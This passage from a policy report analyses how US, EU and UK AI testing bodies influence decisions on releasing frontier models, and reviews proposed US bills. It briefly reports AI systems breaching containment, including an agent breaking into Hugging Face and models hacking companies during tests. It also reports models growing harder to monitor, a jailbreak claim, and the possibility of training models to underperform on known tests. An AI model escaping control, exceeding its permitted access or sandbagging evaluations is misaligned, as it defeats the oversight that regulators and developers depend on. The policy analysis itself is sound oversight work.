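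The order also does not specify what happens if the reviewers find something alarming. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, not whether it is safe to release. After the 30 days, the developer may release it. On paper, then, the developer makes the decision with advice from the government. The FDA and the nuclear regulator, by contrast, receive advice and decide whether a company may proceed.

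One clause provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and a third provides that the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. The first clause is narrower than a promise never to block a model, as Anthropic discovered ten days later.

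### Two interventions in June

Four steps followed between 12 June and 8 July. The public record contains no assessment that explains any of them.

| Date | Step | What is public about the assessment behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its findings are secret |
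| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request | OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do, but no agency's evaluation is public |
| About 30 June | The export controls on Anthropic end | CAISI's director had held technical meetings with the company, but there is no published assessment |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release | Nothing |

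Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or know-how abroad, but in this case they barred foreign nationals from using the two models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic shut both models down, so Americans lost access too. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the company said the rule was so complex to enforce that it had no choice.

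The trouble began when another private organisation made claims about a jailbreak for Fable, a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Cato writes that the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and that there was no report of an expert-led evaluation.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it just before it went offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser. Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the controls, appears to have had less influence.

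CAISI's tests may have alarmed these officials, or the officials may have overruled reassuring results. Anthropic's account supports the second possibility, but the company had an incentive to stress the assurances, which may have come from an office other than CAISI. As long as the findings stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision agreed with CAISI's advice, let alone whether the advice changed it.

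The decision may also have had little to do with Fable's safeguards. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links the export restrictions to that dispute. Both explanations could be true, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have taken a report of a jailbreak more seriously than a similar report about another company.

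The shutdown lasted nineteen days and ended around 30 June, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. Fable returned with new guardrails that limited its capabilities and switched users to weaker models more often.

CAISI may have had more influence at this stage. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and the new guardrails seem to address a technical concern. If CAISI suggested or tested them, it affected the terms of the model's return even though it had little say in the shutdown. But Cato attributes the end of the controls to private negotiations, and nobody has published evidence that the guardrails were necessary or worked.

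OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June but instead began with a small group of partners, whose participation it disclosed to the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it did this at the government's request. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

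Executive Order 14409 did not call for the delay that the government obtained from OpenAI. The framework due under the order was not expected until 1 August. Even under a finished framework, OpenAI would only have shared the model with the government before releasing it to trusted partners, because the order sets no waiting period between release to partners and release to the public.

OpenAI showed officials the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models before the launch, but the public has not learned which agency examined them, what worried it or what had changed by 8 July. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. The NSA may have tried out early versions of its benchmarks on GPT-5.6, but that is a guess. The officials may also have had no specific finding and wanted time to examine the models.

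### The argument about licensing

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing, in which developers wait for the government's consent although no law requires it. In its view, the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, without explicit authority from Congress. It calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order's clause on licensing. The controls undercut the clause politically but did not breach it, because the Commerce Department used a different power.

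Cato usually wants much less regulation than the Center for American Progress, but it too sees "a licensing system in disguise". It considers the informal system worse in some respects than drug approval by the FDA, which must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and whose decisions companies can challenge. AI developers have no published standard to meet and nowhere to appeal. This comparison is a little generous to the FDA, which approved aducanumab on grounds its advisers had not voted on. But Biogen, the drug's maker, at least knew which agency was deciding and under which law.

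The administration describes its review as voluntary, and the text of the order supports that description. No law requires developers to submit models. OpenAI agreed to the government's request and may have had its own good reasons, since it sells services to the government and may have shared some of the concern about hacking. The delay was also short, with twelve days between the limited preview and the report that the model was clear for release, compared with the 30 the order allows for the government's own access.

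Critics reply that OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline and that the export controls were only two weeks old, so nobody would have needed to make an explicit threat. This is plausible, but the Center for American Progress infers it from the timing, not from anything OpenAI has said about its motives.

Cato goes further and concludes that companies that refuse these tests will probably face retaliation. The Anthropic episode is weak evidence for that claim, because Anthropic says it had cooperated with testing. If that account is right, cooperation does not protect developers. In one way this is worse for them than a licensing requirement, because a licensed company at least knows it has permission.

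The label fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI was ready to release the model but held it back until the government agreed. Whether it fits the whole system depends on what happens with later models. According to CBS News, Altman has said that OpenAI also submitted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for review, but submitting a model does not necessarily mean waiting for permission to release it. The best test would be if a developer released a covered model against the government's wishes, but none appears to have tried. Developers may fear the consequences, or the requests so far may have been too minor to contest.

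Even if this review was a form of licensing, it did not make the testers powerful. In *Bennett v. Spear*, the wildlife agency's opinion was coercive because other agencies risked legal penalties for ignoring it. In June 2026, the pressure on developers came from the White House and the Commerce Department, which could apply it with or without a CAISI finding. Developers therefore had to consider what senior officials wanted, even though those officials were free to ignore the tests.

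The Center for American Progress and Cato both want the government to have some power over dangerous models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Cato wants a statute with clear limits. Several bills would replace the voluntary system, including one from November that would make reviews compulsory (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

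### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, two days after its deadline, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret and did not require anyone to release test results or disclose which companies took part. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

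The government has good reasons to keep part of such a review secret. If the exact tests were known, developers could train a model to do badly on them while it remained dangerous in other ways, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry the United States most. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should be classified, but notes that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods stayed secret. Companies could therefore work out for themselves whether the rules applied.

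Hacking ability is harder to express as a number. Earlier US policy set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation used to train a model. A developer can calculate that figure before training begins, but it measures danger poorly. De Mooy points out that better algorithms, or cheap further training, can make a model more capable without taking it past the threshold. She would use a public threshold only as a first screen, to tell developers that a review is likely, and then test the model itself.

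The meaning of "up to 30 days" is also unsettled. De Mooy argues that nobody has defined when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. As the order is written, a developer that hears nothing may release its model. But if developers believe that the government can take a model offline after release, they may wait for explicit approval even though the order doesn't require it. De Mooy would require the government, when the period ends, either to allow the release or to name the law it is using to block it and explain why.

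According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations have access as trusted partners, and nobody has published how the government and developers chose them. These organisations can repair their systems or build products before their competitors have seen the model. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other. The example is hypothetical, but no public rule would prevent it.

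The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA director both setting the standard for a covered model and deciding whether a model meets it, because this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres do not depend on developers for funding, but they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose judgement they were checking. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

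Congress may make some of this public. Several senators wrote to the administration over the summer to ask about the framework. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and incoming committee chairs have promised investigations that include oversight of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A hearing could establish what CAISI told officials in June, which would be the most useful fact for judging its influence.

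### CAISI after the order

CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments of models at about the time of the export controls. In the week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop while they carried out the order. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. A White House spokeswoman praised his work and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The pause might have been a reasonable precaution while agencies decided what to classify, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

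CAISI continued to run tests inside the government after the halt in publication, but it lost one of its few ways to make its findings awkward to ignore. In 1966 the reactor committee got the Atomic Energy Commission to act on core melting because the Commission did not want the public to read a critical letter. CAISI can no longer apply that pressure, because customers and journalists cannot ask why a minister or a company disregarded a report they have never seen. Its staff should now be freer to be blunt in private, but that will help only if the officials who make the decisions read their work.

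CAISI's leadership was also unstable, with three heads in a year when its main task was to win a place in a new system of review. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April and was out four days later. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as acting head while continuing to run the larger agency.

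On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute and places no duties on companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but had gained no new powers from the change.

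On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has a role as well. With members this senior, the group could settle disputes between departments like those over Mythos. But its members already had access to the president, and none of those named in these reports comes from CAISSI.

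On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would mean that their involvement began before the executive order.

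In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, gave a similar account to the Associated Press. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article also puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, which matches its congressional funding without the loan.

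Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to Trump could bring CAISSI more attention and money, and the events of June give them a reasonable argument. CAISI was then an ordinary part of the Commerce Department, further from the president, and its tests seem to have had little influence. An assessor that works closer to the decision-makers has a better chance of being included in their discussions.

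But moving the staff could make CAISSI and the White House agree more often without giving CAISSI more influence. Staff would answer informally to the officials they advise, and they saw the White House remove a director after four days, so they have an incentive to find what those officials expect. An informal arrangement also leaves few records for a court or congressional committee to review. The case for the move would be stronger if the administration let the staff publish reports again, because outsiders could then at least compare the findings with the decisions.

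The administration is also giving private auditors a larger role. On the day Trump signed the order on terminology, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates to implement it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

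These auditors may get deeper access to the models than CAISSI had, because they will work inside the companies. But a company that hires an auditor can usually limit what the auditor sees, or choose a different one next time. The milestones also give CAISSI no part in checking the auditors' work. Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies set up or hire their own evaluators, a question the accord does not settle.

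The White House also used the December meeting to repeat "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies did not pose an immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. Banks and internet companies would want to rely on that conclusion, but CNA's account of the statement does not identify the agency that reached it or the evidence behind it.

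## The EU scientific panel and the UK AI Security Institute

Unlike CAISI, the European Union's panel of independent scientists has a formal route to an enforcer. It can send an alert to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can then require changes to a model or have it withdrawn. Through its AI Security Institute, the United Kingdom spends far more on testing than the United States, but the institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot order them to do anything.

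### Who sits on the EU panel

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and provides for a scientific panel to help the European Commission enforce the rules. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission invites applications and chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three.

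The European Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and appointed all 60 panel members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began two months later. The Commission says most members work in academia. The panel includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

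Panel members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The regulation does less to make them independent of the Commission, which selects them, decides whether to renew their terms and appoints the chair on their recommendation. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure. Members are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they receive no fee for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

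But they can prepare one whenever they like, so the panel, unlike an FDA advisory committee, can raise a risk that the AI Office has overlooked or would prefer to leave alone.

### From an alert to an order

Article 90 of the AI Act allows the panel to send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Meeting those conditions brings extra duties for the developer, and the law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

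An alert must include a contact at the developer, a description of the facts and the panel's reasons. A majority of members must vote for it, which means at least 31 on a full panel. The panel then sends it to the AI Office through a secure online system.

An alert concerns a particular model, so it is poorly suited to a general warning. The reactor committee's 1966 letter on core melting would not have fitted this form easily, because it dealt with a weakness common to many large plants. The panel can raise such a concern in an ordinary opinion, but the regulation sets no deadline for the AI Office to consider such opinions.

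Once an alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, and it can ask for more information before it decides. If it chooses not to act, it closes the alert. The Act's introductory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations. But recitals explain a law without creating duties, and Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Commission can also investigate a model without an alert.

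The regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is odd, because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer. The panel therefore has less formal influence over the decision-maker than the US weapons safety board does, because the board's recommendations require a reasoned answer.

The public might never learn that the panel had sent an alert. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal confidential business information or damage the EU's strategic interests. This publication rule does not mention alerts, and panel members must not disclose confidential information. If the AI Office could close an alert without the public knowing, it would be under less pressure than the Atomic Energy Commission was in 1966.

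If the Commission acts, it has strong powers. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Power | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| Evaluate the model, with access to its source code if needed | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
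| Require measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the developer | At most 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines come under Article 101 of the Act, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the same ceiling for companies that break the rules on labelling AI-generated content. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

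The Act does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, but without one the Commission would have trouble showing that withdrawal was necessary. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Many cases may end this way, since negotiating a change is quicker than litigating a withdrawal.

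A developer must assess and reduce the risks of its most advanced models, but it does not need the Commission's permission to release one. The model stays available while the panel votes and the AI Office considers the alert. A new medicine, by contrast, stays off the market until a regulator approves it.

How much this matters depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within hours, but withdrawing a model that was published for anyone to download will not recover the copies people already have. A power that applies only after release may come too late for downloadable models.

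### What the panel can see

The panel must ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, because it cannot do so itself. A third of its members, or 20 on a full panel, must authorise the request. The member leading the task has to show that the task would be impossible without the information. The AI Office then weighs the request against the developer's interest in keeping trade secrets.

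If the developer hands over the documents, the regulation lets only that lead member and the appointed contributors, normally two, read them. An alert needs 31 votes, so most of those voting may have to rely on three colleagues' account of the evidence, and a cautious member might reasonably abstain. The restriction protects companies from leaks, a real danger in a panel of 60, but it makes an alert harder to pass when the strongest evidence is confidential.

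Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint panel members as independent experts to evaluate a model, which can give them closer access to it. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Such an appointment could give a few experts more influence than an alert would, because the Commission's power to require safety measures depends on what an evaluation finds. Officials who could not repeat the tests would have to rely heavily on the results.

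### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, days after two serious incidents became public. OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during security tests. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports in *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* that both companies informed the Commission before they told the public. The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office.

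Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official had promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers. On 29 August the AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about the safety and security of models, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

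On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel then contributed questions to new requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

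This is some evidence of influence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject at its special meeting, but the AI Office may have raised it with the panel first. The Office was also already in contact with both companies about the incidents, so it would very likely have questioned them without the panel. The panel probably affected the wording and detail of the requests more than the decision to send them.

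The panel appears to have done this work without using its formal powers. The Commission says it contributed questions to the AI Office's own requests, and does not mention a vote by a third of the panel's members. No qualified alert had become public by late November, and the Commission did not mention one in its account of the panel's meeting on 23 November. The panel used that meeting to plan work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

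The panel had existed for less than six months, so it might not have had the evidence for an alert. It may also have seen no need for one while the AI Office was taking its advice. An alert would be most useful if the office refused to act, and there is no public sign that the two have disagreed.

Some outsiders want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The second request is the stronger one, because a court might overturn a fine based on poor information.

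Politics may also slow the Commission down. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. The Commission, unlike the panel, has to weigh such threats when it decides whether to act on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If the Commission wanted to act, an alert could help by showing that independent scientists had asked for action, but the Commission could also close the alert if it did not want to act.

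### How the UK institute works

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put the AI Security Institute's planned funding up to the end of the decade at £400 million, compared with £10 million to improve existing regulators' work on AI.

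Developers give the institute access to models under voluntary agreements, often before release. Sometimes they supply a version without the usual safeguards, so that testers can find out what the model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The institute tests whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they might evade human control, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. It publishes some of its results, along with research papers and Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It keeps other findings private because they could help attackers or expose a company's secrets.

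No statute gives the institute a right to see a model or requires a developer to respond to its findings, but the Commission can fine a company that refuses it access. However, the institute has its own staff and testing systems and can examine a model directly, while the EU panel consists of part-time advisers who depend on others for evidence.

### Testing Mythos

In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the US government to set up its own review. One set of tests used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these a year earlier.

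The institute also built a simulated company network and told Mythos to take it over. The attack required 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

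Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete such an attack, but with so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

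Anthropic limited the model to selected partners when announcing it, about a week before the results were published, so they did not cause the restriction. Earlier private results may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic had also tested the model itself and reached similar conclusions about its ability.

The institute's testing had a clearer effect on the UK government's advice to other companies. Within days, ministers cited it in an open letter urging business leaders to improve their defences. The letter imposed no requirements, and some firms would have reacted to Anthropic's announcement alone. But a company's warning about its own powerful product can sound like advertising, so confirmation from a government tester probably made the warning more persuasive.

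This evaluation was not a hard test of the institute's independence, because the institute agreed with Anthropic's own public claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. A better test would be if a developer called a model safe and the institute publicly disagreed. The institute might hesitate to disagree, since the developer could respond by withholding its next model.

### Whether the institute should regulate

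The Tony Blair Institute's paper, written with people from industry, academia and civil society, recommends giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law without making it a regulator. It argues that developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute because they trust it as a technical body, and that the power to punish them would damage this trust. This fits Aghion and Tirole's finding that agents may withhold information from a principal who could overrule them. A company may also help testers use its model well, help that is hard to secure by threatening a fine.

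The paper still warns of dangers in leaving the institute as an ordinary part of a government department. Its example is the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government planned to make independent but never did. The paper says the centre became less effective as a result, and suggests the National Data Guardian as a better model. The Guardian issues guidance on health data under a statute and leaves enforcement to the Information Commissioner. The EU divides work similarly between its panel and the AI Office.

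The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to become an independent regulator. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* points out that developers' safety commitments remain voluntary, and proposes three licences:

- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which would require plans for shutting down a dangerous system;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second;
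- an application licence for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability.

A developer would then need permission before training, when a model's design is still easy to change. However, the compute licence would also cover many data centres that could not, alone, train a model at the 10²⁵ limit in any practical time. A data centre exactly at the licensing threshold would need to run at full speed for more than three years to train one such model.

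The regulator ControlAI proposes would have a board with the power to shut models down and a separate scientific group to advise it. If the AI Security Institute merged with this regulator, the question of how far advice influences decisions would therefore still arise between the scientists and the board.

ControlAI says the government has already promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one. Even if it has, that would be a much smaller change than giving the institute the power to license. The US reactor committee, for example, is a statutory body but has no power to license.

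The case against a restrictive regime has weakened since 2024. That year, the Tony Blair Institute said in a paper that frontier models posed limited risks in cyber security and other areas of national security, and so did not justify strict regulation on those grounds. Nineteen months later, a model completed a simulated attack on an entire company network. That result does not undermine the paper's point about trust, which might matter more as models become more dangerous and testers need fuller access.

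OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily briefed the European Commission on their incidents, although it was about to gain the power to fine them. This is a little evidence that enforcement powers do not necessarily end cooperation. But telling officials about an incident shortly before the press hears of it is much easier for a company than giving them an unreleased model without its safeguards. The companies also knew that the Commission could soon demand the same information.

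Parliament could instead require developers to give the institute access and leave any decision about a model to ministers or another regulator. Developers could then no longer punish the institute for a critical report by withholding the next model. They might still share less than they do now if they expected the institute to pass its findings to someone who could stop a release. A duty to give access also needs enforcement, as the US weapons safety board has found.

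When the Tony Blair Institute published its paper in September 2024, the UK government was drafting a bill that would reportedly make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI institute into an arm's-length body. By September 2026 ministers had not introduced the bill. A developer can therefore still legally refuse to let the AI institute test its next model.

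## Proposed laws that would link AI assessment to a power to stop release

A developer can lawfully release an AI model even after British or American testers find a dangerous capability in it. Several proposals in the United States would attach legal consequences to such a finding. One bill would generally require developers to follow the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model. A weaker draft would mainly fine developers for breaking transparency and audit rules. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

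### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) details how approval regulation, which the FDA uses for drugs, could apply to frontier AI, using the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types as a template.

Under this plan, a developer needs permission to train, and again to release, any model whose training would use more computation than a set threshold. Before training, it applies for an authorisation, describing the model, the timetable, its security measures and how it expects the model's capabilities to grow. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for lawful release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. If the developer passes those experiments, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

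*Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Certification shares the credit with pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators. The figure also leaves out the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The aviation agency had full formal authority over approval, but it certified that type after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

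*Certified Safe* identifies several difficulties with the plan. A developer could avoid the second approval by using a finished model inside the company. The regulator must think of every requirement that matters, and each one needs a reliable experiment to test it. A computation threshold may catch harmless models, and reviews could slow American developers. *Certified Safe* therefore urges agencies, companies and researchers to improve their tests well before any such law takes effect.

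Carpenter and his co-author, Carson Ezell, share more fundamental doubts. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can keep changing a model. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build a product on it, so it is not obvious which should apply for approval. A drug trial might also show that three patients in a thousand suffer liver damage, but no trial can give a comparable figure for a model's part in a future attack on a power grid. Some of the harm may also affect people who never used the model.

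The effect of an unreliable test depends heavily on whether developers must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average it will flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. If developers must pass the test before release, the regulator stops most of the dangerous models but also holds back more than twice as many safe ones. If the government must prove that a model is probably dangerous, it cannot stop any of them on this evidence. A law that let the government act on a serious risk, even one below 50 per cent, could allow it to stop all the flagged models.

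### A veto that expires

The American AI Security Act is the current bill closest to approval regulation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced it on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had complained in June that President Trump's executive order on AI security was "purely voluntary" and lacked "real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

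MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider search than the executive order's. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could release the model if the government failed to finish the review in time.

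The NSA would therefore have something close to a veto, as long as it met the deadline. Allowing release after the deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also means that a dangerous model could be released because the NSA had too few staff to review it in time.

American drug law once had a similar rule. After a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* notes that the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and the company could sell it if the agency did nothing. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed thalidomide, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, and in 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required the agency to approve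 a drug before it could be sold. Kelsey could restart the clock because the law let her find an application incomplete. The NSA's reviewers would be in a weaker position if they could extend the review only once.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require private assessment and give the commerce secretary an emergency power, but it has no approval stage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

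The bill covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" developers, which have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The developer must give the assessor access to its records, staff and systems.

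The assessor judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

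At least every six months, the assessor reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond to any recommended changes, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. This duty to answer is more demanding than the US energy secretary's, because the adviser judges the response. But the developer may still release a model after the assessor calls its response inadequate. The bill fines developers for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or file reports, but not for exceeding the level of risk the assessor accepts.

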